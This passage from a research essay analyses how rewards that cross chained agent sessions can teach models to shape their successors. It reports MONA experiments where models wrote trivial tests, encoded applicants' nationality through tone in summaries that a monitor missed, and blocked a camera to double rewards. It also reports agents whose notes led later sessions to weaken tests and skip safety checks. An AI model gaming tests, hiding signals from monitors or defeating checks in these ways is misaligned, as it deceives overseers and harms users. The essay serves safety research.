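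The crudest reward pays for summarising at all. A June 2026 method shares its name with the web-search method *ReSum* but is a different system. This *ReSum* trains a model to summarise its progress while it solves mathematics problems. Its developers found that inserting a phrase such as "In summary" into a failed attempt, then letting the model continue, raised accuracy by up to 30%. They add a bonus to the reward of 1 for a correct answer:

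$$\frac{0.2\,N_{\text{own}} + 0.05\,N_{\text{inserted}}}{N_{\text{own}} + N_{\text{inserted}}},$$

where $N_{\text{own}}$ counts the summaries that the model began itself and $N_{\text{inserted}}$ counts those that the trainer prompted by inserting a phrase. The paper describes the bonus as 0.2 for each spontaneous summary, but the formula is an average, so ten summaries earn no more than one.

The bonus does not depend on whether the answer is right. If summarising lowered the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 35%, the average reward would still rise from 0.5 to 0.55. The method compares rollouts with summaries both to rollouts without them and to one another. The second comparison limits this danger because the bonus largely cancels. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 41.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 37.6% for GRPO. The method also branches rollouts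 at summaries to compare continuations, so the bonus may have contributed little to this gain. The summaries stay in the same context as the reasoning they summarise, so the result is at most indirect evidence about handoffs.

### The three options with a judge

Return to the session that can choose FINISH, DOCUMENT or LOWER THE BAR. Suppose a judge inspects the repository and notes when session 1 ends, and rates the three handoffs 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. With a weight of 0.5 added to per-session grading, the returns are

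$$\begin{aligned}
\text{FINISH:} &\quad 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.90\\
\text{DOCUMENT:} &\quad 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.15\\
\text{LOWER THE BAR:} &\quad 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.90.
\end{aligned}$$

DOCUMENT wins clearly. If the options are equally likely, training pushes its score up by 0.056 and each of the others down by 0.028. Any weight above 1/7 lets DOCUMENT beat FINISH. No discount between sessions could achieve this with the same editable tests.

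Now let the judge be fooled. Session 1 weakens the tests and describes the edit as removing outdated requirements, and the judge believes it. LOWER THE BAR wins once its rating exceeds 0.9, the rating for DOCUMENT. Changing the weight does not move this threshold, because both options cost session 1 the same amount of effort. If weakening the tests is a quick edit that leaves session 1's own pass rate at 0.8, however, the threshold falls to

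$$0.9 - \frac{0.1}{w},$$

which is 0.7 at a weight of 0.5. The judge then needs to overrate the handoff by only 0.3, where before it had to overrate it by 0.5. Raising the weight to 1 moves the threshold back up to 0.8.

A judge can cause trouble without being fooled every time. If it rates LOWER THE BAR 1.0 when it accepts the explanation and 0.4 when it does not, it must accept session 1's explanation in more than five cases out of six for LOWER THE BAR to beat DOCUMENT in the original example. That threshold is high, but training can also improve the explanations, because it makes those that earn higher ratings more likely. A developer therefore cannot assume that the judge's error rate measured before training will stay the same.

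### Scores that require running the successor

A rating fixed at the session boundary gives session 1 no credit for anything the successor does. The rating does not change if the weakened tests let the successor pass. It also does not change with luck in the successor's run, which removes much of the noise that training on chain reward has to average out. MONA, which cuts credit between steps, uses an overseer's approval in the same way.

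The protection disappears if the trainer measures the score by running successors. *ContextPilot* does this for agents that edit their own context with tools for taking notes, deleting messages and folding up old history. It divides each rollout into snapshots at these edits and starts extra continuations from edits that look important because they change the context's length a lot or leave the model more uncertain about what to write next. A snapshot's reward is the average final reward of all sampled rollouts that pass through it.

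If three of four continuations succeed, the snapshot earns 0.75, ignoring small terms for formatting and invalid tool calls. A snapshot with only one continuation earns that rollout's result, as in broadcasting. Each question gets eight full rollouts and enough extra branches to bring the total to 128 snapshots.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, replacing the single rollout's result with this average raised accuracy on four long-context question-answering tests by 0.8, 1.3, 2.9 and 3.1 points. The smallest gain is about the size of the variation between repeated runs, but the larger ones suggest that averaging helps. In contrast, Wu and colleagues found in their preliminary trial that rewarding summaries by the next turn's success rate made training worse. The two results are compatible because *ContextPilot* scores the final answer instead of the next attempt and trains the working agent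 along with its context edits.

An average over successors estimates $Q_2$, so this kind of score restores the cross-session term. The table shows session 1's return with a weight of 0.5 under four ways of scoring the handoff.

| How the trainer scores the handoff | FINISH | DOCUMENT | LOWER THE BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating | 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Rating from a judge that gives LOWER THE BAR 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.175 |
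| Share of successors that pass their check | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Share of successors that meet the user's real need | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Rewarding a session based on whether its successors pass gives the same returns as a discount of 0.5 between sessions, and LOWER THE BAR earns the highest return without deceiving anyone. The *ContextPilot* experiments avoid this problem because the agent cannot change the reference answers.

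If the developer asks a judge to predict whether the successor will pass, the result can be the same even if no successor runs, although Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode excludes such predictions. The judge should instead rate whether the handoff serves the user's need, and it should see the changes to the tests as well as the notes. If it reads only the notes, a session can write excellent notes, weaken the tests with a quick edit and still receive a rating of 0.9, which neither rewards nor penalizes the edit.

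### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Adding a bonus to a reward usually changes which behaviour earns the most. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of bonus does not. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any function of the state, called a *potential*, and let every step from state $s$ to state $s'$ earn an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Adding a bonus of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Any other bonus changes the best behaviour in at least one environment.

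The first half follows from a cancellation. Let $\Phi(h)$ be the potential of the handoff $h$, with a potential of zero at the end of the chain. Session 1 earns the bonus $\gamma\Phi(h) - \Phi(s_1)$, and its successor earns $-\Phi(h)$. If credit crosses the boundary with the same discount, session 1's return is

$$R_1 + \gamma\Phi(h) - \Phi(s_1) + \gamma\left[R_2 - \Phi(h)\right] = R_1 + \gamma R_2 - \Phi(s_1).$$

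The handoff's potential cancels out, leaving the original return minus a constant that session 1 cannot affect. The bonus can still speed up learning, because a good potential gives session 1 an early estimate of the successor's likely result.

For the three options, a potential-based bonus therefore cannot correct a weak grader. With the two checks added together, the returns stay at 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, minus the constant, however honest the judge who supplies the potential. A rating that the trainer adds to session 1's reward and never takes back can change which option has the highest return. At a weight of 0.5, the returns become 1.2, 1.75 and 1.8, and at any weight above 0.6, DOCUMENT has the highest.

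Per-session grading sets the discount between sessions to zero, so the formula reduces to $-\Phi(s_1)$ and gives no reward for the handoff. Any reward that makes DOCUMENT better than FINISH here must therefore change the objective. The developer wants that change, but it loses the theorem's protection against side effects.

The theorem does not cover rewards for preserved content, judged quality or the presence of a summary, because the trainer never deducts them later. *Tev*'s progress rewards come closer, but they still change the objective because they leave the final progress score in the total. *ContextPilot*'s average does not need the theorem, because it is a less noisy estimate of the final reward, not an addition to it.

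Jeong and colleagues reject potential-based bonuses as insufficient when memory is limited. These bonuses preserve the optimal policy, but that policy may need unlimited memory, and they want to guide training toward a good policy that fits in a short summary. They therefore deliberately change the objective and fade the change out later.

However, the cancellation happens in every rollout regardless of memory, so a potential-based bonus also leaves the best limited-memory policy unchanged. Such a bonus cannot favour a grounded summary over an invented one that earns the same task reward, which is a better reason for choosing a different kind. The paper's main experiments do not include a potential-based version for comparison. They do show that changing the objective permanently hurt accuracy, which was 9.3 points lower when the summary scores never faded.

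### What makes a handoff useful

The value of a handoff depends partly on which model receives it, and a fixed rating ignores this. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the recipient on 500 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified by switching models partway through each task. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. They switched in both directions at seven points, the latest at the starting model's median number of steps for tasks of similar difficulty. The successor always inherited the edited files. In some runs it also received the full record of the earlier work, a summary by the outgoing model, or a summary it wrote itself from the record. In others it received only the files.

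The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the seven switch points. The single-model figures differ between columns because each comparison includes only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch.

| What the successor inherits | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and full record | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
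| Files and outgoing model's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Files and incoming model's summary | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| No switch, weaker model throughout | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| No switch, stronger model throughout | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

A stronger successor did best without the weaker model's record, while a weaker successor did worst without the stronger model's record. The effect was large for the GPT pair, where dropping the record raised the stronger successor's score by 12.2 points and lowered the weaker successor's by 5.6. A plausible explanation is that a strong model follows the weaker one's mistaken ideas when it can read them, but a weak model needs the stronger one's guidance.

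Even inheriting the files hurt the stronger models. They would have solved 79.2% and 83.7% of tasks by starting from scratch, more than with any continuation. For the Claude pair, restarting also cost less than continuing from the full record, at $0.90 per task against $1.61, including the cost of the abandoned work.

Ganz and colleagues did not test successors of equal ability, the usual case in a chain. Their results still show that a rating of the text alone is incomplete, because it ignores which model will continue the work. In training, a developer can tell the judge which model that is, or use that model to measure the score.

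A good handoff also depends on what its writer has understood. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) introduces 56 small text games with hidden rules that fit into 300 characters. Each game is scored from 0 to 5, and the layout changes with every play, so only the rules are worth passing on. Across six models, average scores were at most 2.21 for agents with no prior knowledge and at least 4.61 for agents with a correct statement of the rules.

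Liu compared a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight sessions that played once each. Each session in the chain received a 300-character note and wrote the next one from that note and its own play. All six models did worse in the chain, by 0.26 to 0.67 points over the last four plays. This loss was 19% to 48% of the single agent's gain over an agent with no information. For most models, the eighth session did about as well as the single agent on its fourth play.

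Two further conditions show where the loss arises. For GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where its loss was largest, the average scores over the last four plays were:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Each note written from the previous note and one play | 1.65 |
| Each note written with access to the records of all earlier plays | 3.47 |
| Each session receives those records instead of a note | 4.29 |
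| One agent plays throughout | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did not lower the score, because a fresh session with the full records did as well as one that had been through the recorded events itself. Compressing the records once into 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points. Repeatedly writing notes from earlier notes lowered it by another 1.82, about 70% of the total loss. Selecting the worst games exaggerates the effect, but across all 56 games, access to the records still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points this model lost. For a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated compression explained only 40% of the loss on its ten worst games.

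Better instructions hardly helped GPT-6.1 Sol. Asking it to revise the inherited note raised its score from 1.65 to 1.98, and asking for a list of confirmed, rejected and open ideas lowered it to 1.57. A limit of 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83. Liu suggests that longer notes help because they have room for observations as well as conclusions. An observation that one session can't explain may let a later one work out a rule, if it is still in the notes.

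Liu did not train any models, so training might succeed where instructions failed. But this finding suggests that a reward for well-written notes would not recover most of the loss, because writers cannot pass on a rule they have not discovered. Such a reward could even do harm if the judge prefers confident conclusions to unexplained observations. A reconstruction reward should be better in this respect because it credits observations whether or not the writer understands them. Saving the raw record for whoever writes the next note, as Liu recommends, helps without changing the reward.

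### Comparing the handoff with none

Liu also argues that evaluations of handoffs need a graded measure of progress and a baseline in which the successor receives nothing. Without that baseline, a developer can tell that one note is better than another but not whether either is better than no note. The notes clearly helped in these games. GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.12 in the chain and 2.21 with no information, while GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, averaged 1.87 and 1.25.

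In the dialogue experiment in *MaxIM*, such a comparison revealed a problem that the summaries' accuracy scores did not. The memory model kept a summary of what a simulated user wanted, and a frozen assistant used it to reply. A memory model trained only on the accuracy of the final summary scored 8.79 out of 10 on that measure, close to the full method's 9.00. But the assistant's satisfaction rating was 0.30 points lower with those summaries than with no memory. The full method raised the rating by only 0.05 points.

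Training could use the same comparison as a reward, $H$, equal to the successor's result with the handoff minus its result without it. If the comparison run starts from the original task, without session 1's notes or edits, session 1 can't affect its result. Subtracting that result then acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average update.

If the comparison run removes session 1's notes but keeps its files, session 1 can affect the results both with and without the notes. Suppose successors with notes pass 60% of the time whether the code is clear or obscure, but successors without notes pass 50% of the time on clear code and 20% on obscure code. The reward for the notes is then 0.1 if session 1 writes clear code and 0.4 if it writes obscure code, so training would favour writing obscure code that makes the successor depend on the notes.

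## Experiments in which an early step learns to shape a later one

Calculations like this one predict which handoffs a reward will favour, but not what a trained model will do. The closest experiment is in Google DeepMind's *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which trained a language model on two-step tasks, with and without passing credit from the second step back to the first. The model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, and to hide forbidden information in a summary, only when credit was passed back.

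### Approval in place of later reward

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of using the full return, it trains the action $a_i$, taken in state $s_i$, on

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's *approval*, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer looks ahead, but has to give the score without seeing what the action led to. If each step is a session, MONA amounts to per-session grading plus a judge's handoff score.

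To implement this, the trainer collects complete rollouts, splits them into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs the usual policy-gradient update.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an undesired strategy earns a high reward through at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient alone. In LOWER THE BAR, for example, weakening the tests earns nothing until a successor takes them.

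In the two experiments with language models, both training methods used the same rewards, and the first step's own reward served as its approval. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of passing credit back from the later step. MAGE's ablation made a similar comparison across repeated attempts at games and simulated tasks, but unlike the first step in MONA's coding task, an attempt there could not change how the next one was graded.

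### Tests first, then code

The coding task uses short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. In step 1, the model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) reads a problem and writes ten tests. A frozen copy of the model rates whether each test has a valid input and a correct expected output, but not how much of the problem the tests cover. In step 2, the model sees the problem and its own tests, and writes the code. Its reward is the share of those tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code. This reward counts ten times as much as the rating of the tests.

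After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it settled on functions that return a constant. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the models trained the ordinary way earned more of the measured reward, but their code did worse on held-out tests.

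The tests from ordinary training may have begun to narrow before a problem appeared in the reward curves. After 300 to 400 steps, the model from ordinary training and the model from MONA both wrote reasonable code. But for a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word, the tests from ordinary training contained only single words and an empty string, while those from MONA included whole sentences.

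The reward function explains the difference. Suppose the model writes ten varied tests, two of which have wrong expected outputs, and then a correct 200-character solution that fails those two. Alternatively, it repeats the sorted-list test ten times and returns the input in about 34 characters. Leaving out formatting terms that are the same in both cases, the rewards are:

| | Varied tests | One trivial test, repeated |
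|---|---|---|
| Rating of the tests, times 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.10 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Penalty for length | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| Return for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Return for writing the tests, MONA | 0.086 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests by more than half a point. MONA reduces that advantage to 0.014 but does not reverse it, because simple tests are easier to get right and the rating ignores coverage. The same gap appeared when LOWER THE BAR took only one quick edit. MONA's model still improved steadily in these runs, so the remaining advantage evidently had little effect.

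This experiment is direct evidence that a step can learn to change what its successor treats as success. It shows that the earlier step influenced the later one and received credit for doing so, but not that the model aimed for this effect. The model was prompted to write no reasoning, and the results can be explained without assuming that it was planning for step 2.

The set-up limits how far the result generalises. Gemini already solved these problems too well for training to show any improvement, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. They believe this instruction affected exploration in subtle ways. An ordinary coding agent might take longer to discover trivial tests, or might never discover them.

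### A summary with a hidden message

The loan task resembles a handoff across a context reset. In step 1, the model summarises a loan application. In step 2, it sees only that summary and accepts or rejects the application. A monitor reads the summary and penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality would be useful. The correct answer was always "accept" for Welsh applicants and "reject" for English ones, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality is

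$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above that. The monitor almost never flagged either one. To find out how the ordinary model scored higher, the team changed only the nationality in each application and kept the correct answer the same. The ordinary model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

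The ordinary model was passing on nationality through tone. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary for a Welsh applicant described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the summary for an otherwise identical English applicant warned of an extremely low margin. Someone reading only one of the summaries would have little reason to suspect a code.

This is a harmful case of informing the successor. The information was accurate and raised the score, but the developers had tried to keep it out of the decision.

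Later in training, the summaries partly became a code that the trained model could read better than the original model could. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the summaries to a frozen copy of the original model and measuring how much of the trained model's reward was lost. Early in ordinary training the loss was small, because the slanted wording influenced the frozen copy too. The loss grew as the model developed the code, and by the end it was close to the loss for MONA's model, about 50%.

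The evidence for a code is the combination of a growing loss and decisions that depended on nationality. A large loss alone does not prove it, because MONA's summaries were neutral and still produced a large loss when the frozen copy, which was worse at making decisions from them, was used.

The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still left nationality out and signalled it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, which steered its exploration toward indirect signals. Removing a penalty may therefore not be enough to make a model write openly.

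### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent is meant to push in one box, after which a camera detects it and ends the episode. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes and collect two rewards.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirms that, in the released results for neural-network agents, ordinary training ended with the agent cheating by blocking the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaving as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and an ideal overseer, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. An early step that blocks the camera changes the environment that later steps inherit and disables the check on their work, without passing them any notes.

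MONA also removed the cheat after an agent had learned it. When training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA took about as long to reach the intended behaviour as it did from scratch. This suggests that cutting credit can remove a bad strategy as well as prevent one, at least in a small grid.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon, the number of future steps that counted toward each action. Cheating became more common as the horizon grew, but the agent needed a longer horizon to learn to cheat when blocking the camera required more boxes. A developer might therefore hope to allow credit across a few sessions without teaching the agent to cheat. That wouldn't stop an agent from learning to weaken tests, because weakened tests raise reward in the very next session.

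### What MONA costs and what the overseer must do

MONA usually earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't optimise the total. In the loan task, the reward it gave up came from using nationality, and in the coding task, its code was better for users. Its main drawback is that it can discourage good strategies that look bad in advance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored the move without seeing the rest of the game would probably have discouraged it. They advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA because they judged the risks too small to justify this drawback.

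In theory, good approval can keep MONA from reducing performance. MONA produces an optimal policy if the overseer's scores equal the future reward that an optimal policy would obtain, and it does at least as well as a weaker expert if the scores equal that expert's future reward. An overseer for coding sessions would have to estimate how much a set of notes will help a successor that has not started, which is much harder than rating one line of tests.

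The overseer must also be able to judge a whole step, because MONA does not prevent a hack that fits inside one. In the coding task, the agent could still read the tests in the second step and hard-code each expected output. This limitation is serious if each session is a step, because a session may last for hours. An agent that writes both tests and code in one session can complete the whole hack within that step. Shorter steps would help, but they would also cut off credit between actions that legitimately depend on one another.

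Finally, approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In another version of the loan experiment, the team gave each summary to a frozen model and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval. MONA's model then learned to signal nationality again. The frozen model was not trained, so the two could not develop a code together, but the summary writer could still learn which wording influenced the frozen model. This experiment supports the concern about scoring handoffs by running successors.

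A better forecaster can create the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly expect a high reward, without telling anyone that the signal was improper. The overseer would then approve the summary because the forecast was accurate.

Heath replaced the ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be intended behaviour or cheating, and the difference between their estimates was used as the approval. The best run never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had only one run. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result therefore does not show whether learned approval would be safe after full training.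 The classifiers also needed examples of cheating to learn from, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because its overseer does not have to recognise the cheat.

### Learning to steer another learner

Research on *opponent shaping* trains an agent to influence how another agent learns. An early method, LOLA (2018), calculated how the opponent's next update would respond to the agent's behaviour. It required knowledge of the opponent's learning rule and looked only a few updates ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed both restrictions with a method called M-FOS. (They are not the team behind SUPO.)

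M-FOS treats each full episode of a game as one move in a larger game. The shaper chooses how to play an episode, the opponent updates its policy afterwards, and the next episode begins. The shaper's return is

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \bar{r}_t,$$

where $\bar{r}_t$ is its total reward in episode $t$. Early play therefore gets credit for rewards that arrive after the opponent has changed. In the simple games, the opponent made 100 updates within one of these sequences.

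M-FOS learned long-term manipulation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how M-FOS first copies its opponent's moves, which encourages cooperation. Once the opponent cooperates consistently, M-FOS alternates between defecting and a strategy that takes most of the gains. But when two M-FOS agents trained together, they learned to cooperate.

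Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied opponent shaping to language models. Both players, the shaper and its opponent, were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and each chose a move by writing a single token. A trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent trained on its reward after every episode, while the shaper trained only at the end of the trial, on its total reward. The shaper also saw a running count of earlier outcomes in the trial.

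The table gives average rewards per round after training. In the baseline, both players trained after every episode on their own rewards.

| Game | Baseline, each player | Shaper | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. The shaper had therefore trained its opponent to keep cooperating while the shaper itself defected almost every time. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting the stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Baseline players usually chose the hare, which is safer, while the shaper got its opponent to hunt the stag with it, and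 both did better.

Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the extra information alone could explain these results. They gave one ordinary learner a count of earlier outcomes within each episode, and it gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, it won or lost depending on the players' initial tendencies. But this count restarted in each episode, whereas the shaper's lasted for the whole trial, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the longer return from that of the longer memory. The results are also weak evidence about notes written in ordinary language, because the players made one-token moves in two-choice games.

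### Opponents and successors

The shaper's weights stay fixed during a trial, so its later episodes are in effect successors that share its weights and reward. An early episode changes the habits of the opponent that later episodes face. On this reading, opponent shaping is a case of changing the work that a successor inherits, with the opponent's weights in place of the repository.

The opponent is a poor model of a successor because it has its own reward and the shaper influences it through repeated training updates. A successor usually has the same weights as session 1 and, under chain reward, the same reward, so session 1 has nothing to gain by exploiting it. If the two do something harmful, the user bears the loss, because the grader failed to measure what the user really needed. This situation is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, because both players want the same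 outcome and the difficulty is coordinating on it.

Shaping a successor should be easier in one respect than shaping the opponent in Garcia Segura and colleagues' work. That opponent had to change its weights before the shaper could benefit, while a successor can act on a note as soon as it reads it. Shared training also teaches the same model both to write a signal and to interpret it, as happened with the loan summaries.

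The comparison with opponents is closer when a chain uses different models with separate rewards. It could also apply to a model that trains on its own live use, since one session can affect the next version's weights. But an agent could learn to steer those updates only if its return included rewards received after them, and one session among thousands would have very little influence on a shared update.

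### What a reader could miss in trained notes

Neither MONA nor the opponent-shaping experiments trained agents on multi-session work with persistent files and then examined their notes. The loan summaries are the closest substitute, and they show that a check on content can miss a signal. Some of the slanted summaries would probably pass a grounding check like the one Jeong and colleagues used. For example, one made an English applicant look risky partly through the true statement that the application included no credit history.

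Farquhar and colleagues saw other signals in an auction experiment that they left out of their main results. Two agents, each with a private limit on what it could pay, bid against each other in a series of auctions. They could earn more by taking turns to win at very low prices. During training, some agents opened with a bid of 0.0001 when their limit was above its historical average and 0.01 when it was below. Others opened at a fixed fraction of their limit. These bids gave the other agent information about the bidder's limit, and rewards rose while the agents were trying them, but none of the signals became stable. The team attributes this to the learning set-up, which had longer episodes and two agents changing at once.

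Cursor's published example of a Composer summary reads like ordinary notes, although one summary from an early checkpoint cannot rule out a hidden convention. There is reason to expect fewer such conventions in coding than in the loan task. In the loan task, knowing the applicant's nationality could raise the average reward from 0.4 to 1, but the model would not state it. A coding session can usually write down what its successor needs to know, so a hidden signal would add little. The incentive to use one is stronger for information that a judge would penalise or that the model has learned not to mention, such as the fact that a test no longer checks anything.

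## The argument that chained training rewards successor-shaping

MONA's experiments used tasks built to bring out the behaviour. The argument that ordinary training on chained sessions would also teach agents to shape their successors has five premises:

1. The successor's result enters the return for the session that wrote the handoff.
2. The contents of the handoff can change what the successor does.
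3. The policy sometimes produces handoffs that change it in different ways.
4. Some of these handoffs raise the successor's graded result more than others do.
5. The difference is large enough for training to find it among the noise.

If all five hold, training makes the higher-scoring handoffs more likely.

Most of the premises correspond to parts of the average push that the successor's reward gives to the score of a handoff $h$,

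$$\pi(h)\left[Q_2(h) - \bar{Q}_2\right]$$

where $Q_2(h)$ is the successor's average graded result after $h$ and $\bar{Q}_2$ is the average over all the policy's handoffs. If premise 1 fails, this term is missing from the update. If premise 2 or 4 fails, the bracket is zero for every handoff. For a handoff that the policy never produces, $\pi(h)$ is zero. The expression leaves out session 1's own reward, so a handoff that costs session 1 more than it earns the successor can still become rarer.

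### Where the successor's result reaches the writer

Premise 1 holds for Composer, SUPO and CORAL because they use broadcasting, which satisfies it. It also holds for LaMer, MAGE, *ContextPilot* and fine-tuning on successful chains. In the web-search method *ReSum*, it holds for the agent that searches but not for the summariser.

The premise doesn't hold for per-session grading, including the main method in *Reasoning Cache*, or for MONA when the overseer's approval doesn't depend on what happens next. But rewarding a session based on a judge's accurate prediction of the successor's result produces the same average update as rewarding it based on the result itself, so the premise should cover predictions too.

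There is little public evidence about commercial models other than Composer. No published method passes reward between coding sessions held on different days in the same persistent repository.

### What an agent's own notes can do

Premises 2 and 3 have much better support. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless tasks, let them write notes, and loaded the notes into fresh sessions on other tasks. In one experiment, the agent did a low-stakes coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user told it to stop asking for confirmation. A later session faced a high-stakes task in which it should have asked the user or run a safety check before acting. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped this step in less than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

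Another of their experiments comes close to LOWER THE BAR. The agent repaired outdated tests for correct code that it could not edit, so it was right to update the tests. Its notes often recorded a rule to update the test whenever test and code disagreed. Liang and colleagues then gave the agent a correct test and code with a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave an unknown role administrator rights. The agent should have left the test failing and reported the problem. After ten repair sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test in 82.3% of runs with its notes so that it no longer caught the fault. The rate was 3.2% without the notes and 0.8% with a raw transcript in their place.

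The form in which an agent passes on its experience can therefore matter a great deal, even when the successor is the same model. Across five models, 69% to 94% of the notes about confirmation stated a standing rule, and the rest were narrower.

The evidence for premise 4 is less direct, because these experiments mostly measured harm, not reward. The closest they came to measuring reward was with ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. Notes from the same kind of test repair raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. A grader that checked only whether the tests passed would have counted this as a 45-point improvement. Claude Fable 5's rate rose only from 18% to 19%, so whether premise 4 holds can depend on the successor.

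Liang and colleagues did not train the writers on these later results. Their experiments show that what such training would need already exists, but they don't show what the training would produce.

### Why a rare shortcut may spread slowly

The earlier rollout counts suggest that training can detect a large effect quickly even when the behaviour is rare. But a behaviour that training reinforces can still become rarer if training reinforces an alternative more strongly.

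Suppose session 1 initially chooses LOWER THE BAR 1% of the time and otherwise chooses FINISH and DOCUMENT equally often. Under chain reward with both checks added, the first average update raises DOCUMENT's score by 0.048 and LOWER THE BAR's by only 0.004, before multiplying by the step size. With a step size of 0.1, DOCUMENT reaches about 98% after 2,000 updates, while LOWER THE BAR falls to about 0.4%. LOWER THE BAR eventually becomes the most likely choice because it has the highest return, but this takes several thousand more updates. When it started at one third, it reached 90% after about 290 updates.

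A developer who stopped after 2,000 updates would see better documentation and almost no weakened tests. Whether the argument's conclusion holds in a real training run therefore depends on how often the model already produces the relevant handoff. The overbroad notes are more worrying than rare sabotage because they were already the most common kind before any training on chain reward.

MONA's coding task is still the most direct evidence for premise 5, although its unusual instructions may have made trivial tests easier to discover. No published experiment has applied chain reward to agents that can edit the tests their successors must pass.

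### Helpful notes and long episodes

One response is that the conclusion is trivial, because a good note also shapes the successor, and developers use chain reward because they want better notes. This is correct, so the five premises alone are not enough to predict harm. That prediction also requires some harmful handoff to earn more reward than the helpful ones the policy would otherwise write.

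The conclusion can still be tested. If a habit has no effect on session 1's own score, per-session grading does not consistently encourage or discourage it, while chain reward should make it more common if it raises the successor's score and less common if it lowers it. Helpful notes are also hard to tell from harmful ones by reading them. The rule to update failing tests was good advice in the repositories where the agents learned it. Liang and colleagues had a model rate how far each note about confirmation went beyond the user's instruction, and the ratings did not consistently predict how often agents with those notes acted unsafely.

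A more technical objection is that a chain is only a long episode. Reinforcement learning already rewards step 10 for making step 50 easier, and an agent working in a single context can weaken a test and pass it later. The derivation behind SUPO shows that context resets contribute nothing to the gradient. On this view, a successor is the same agent at a later step, so chained training rewards nothing new.

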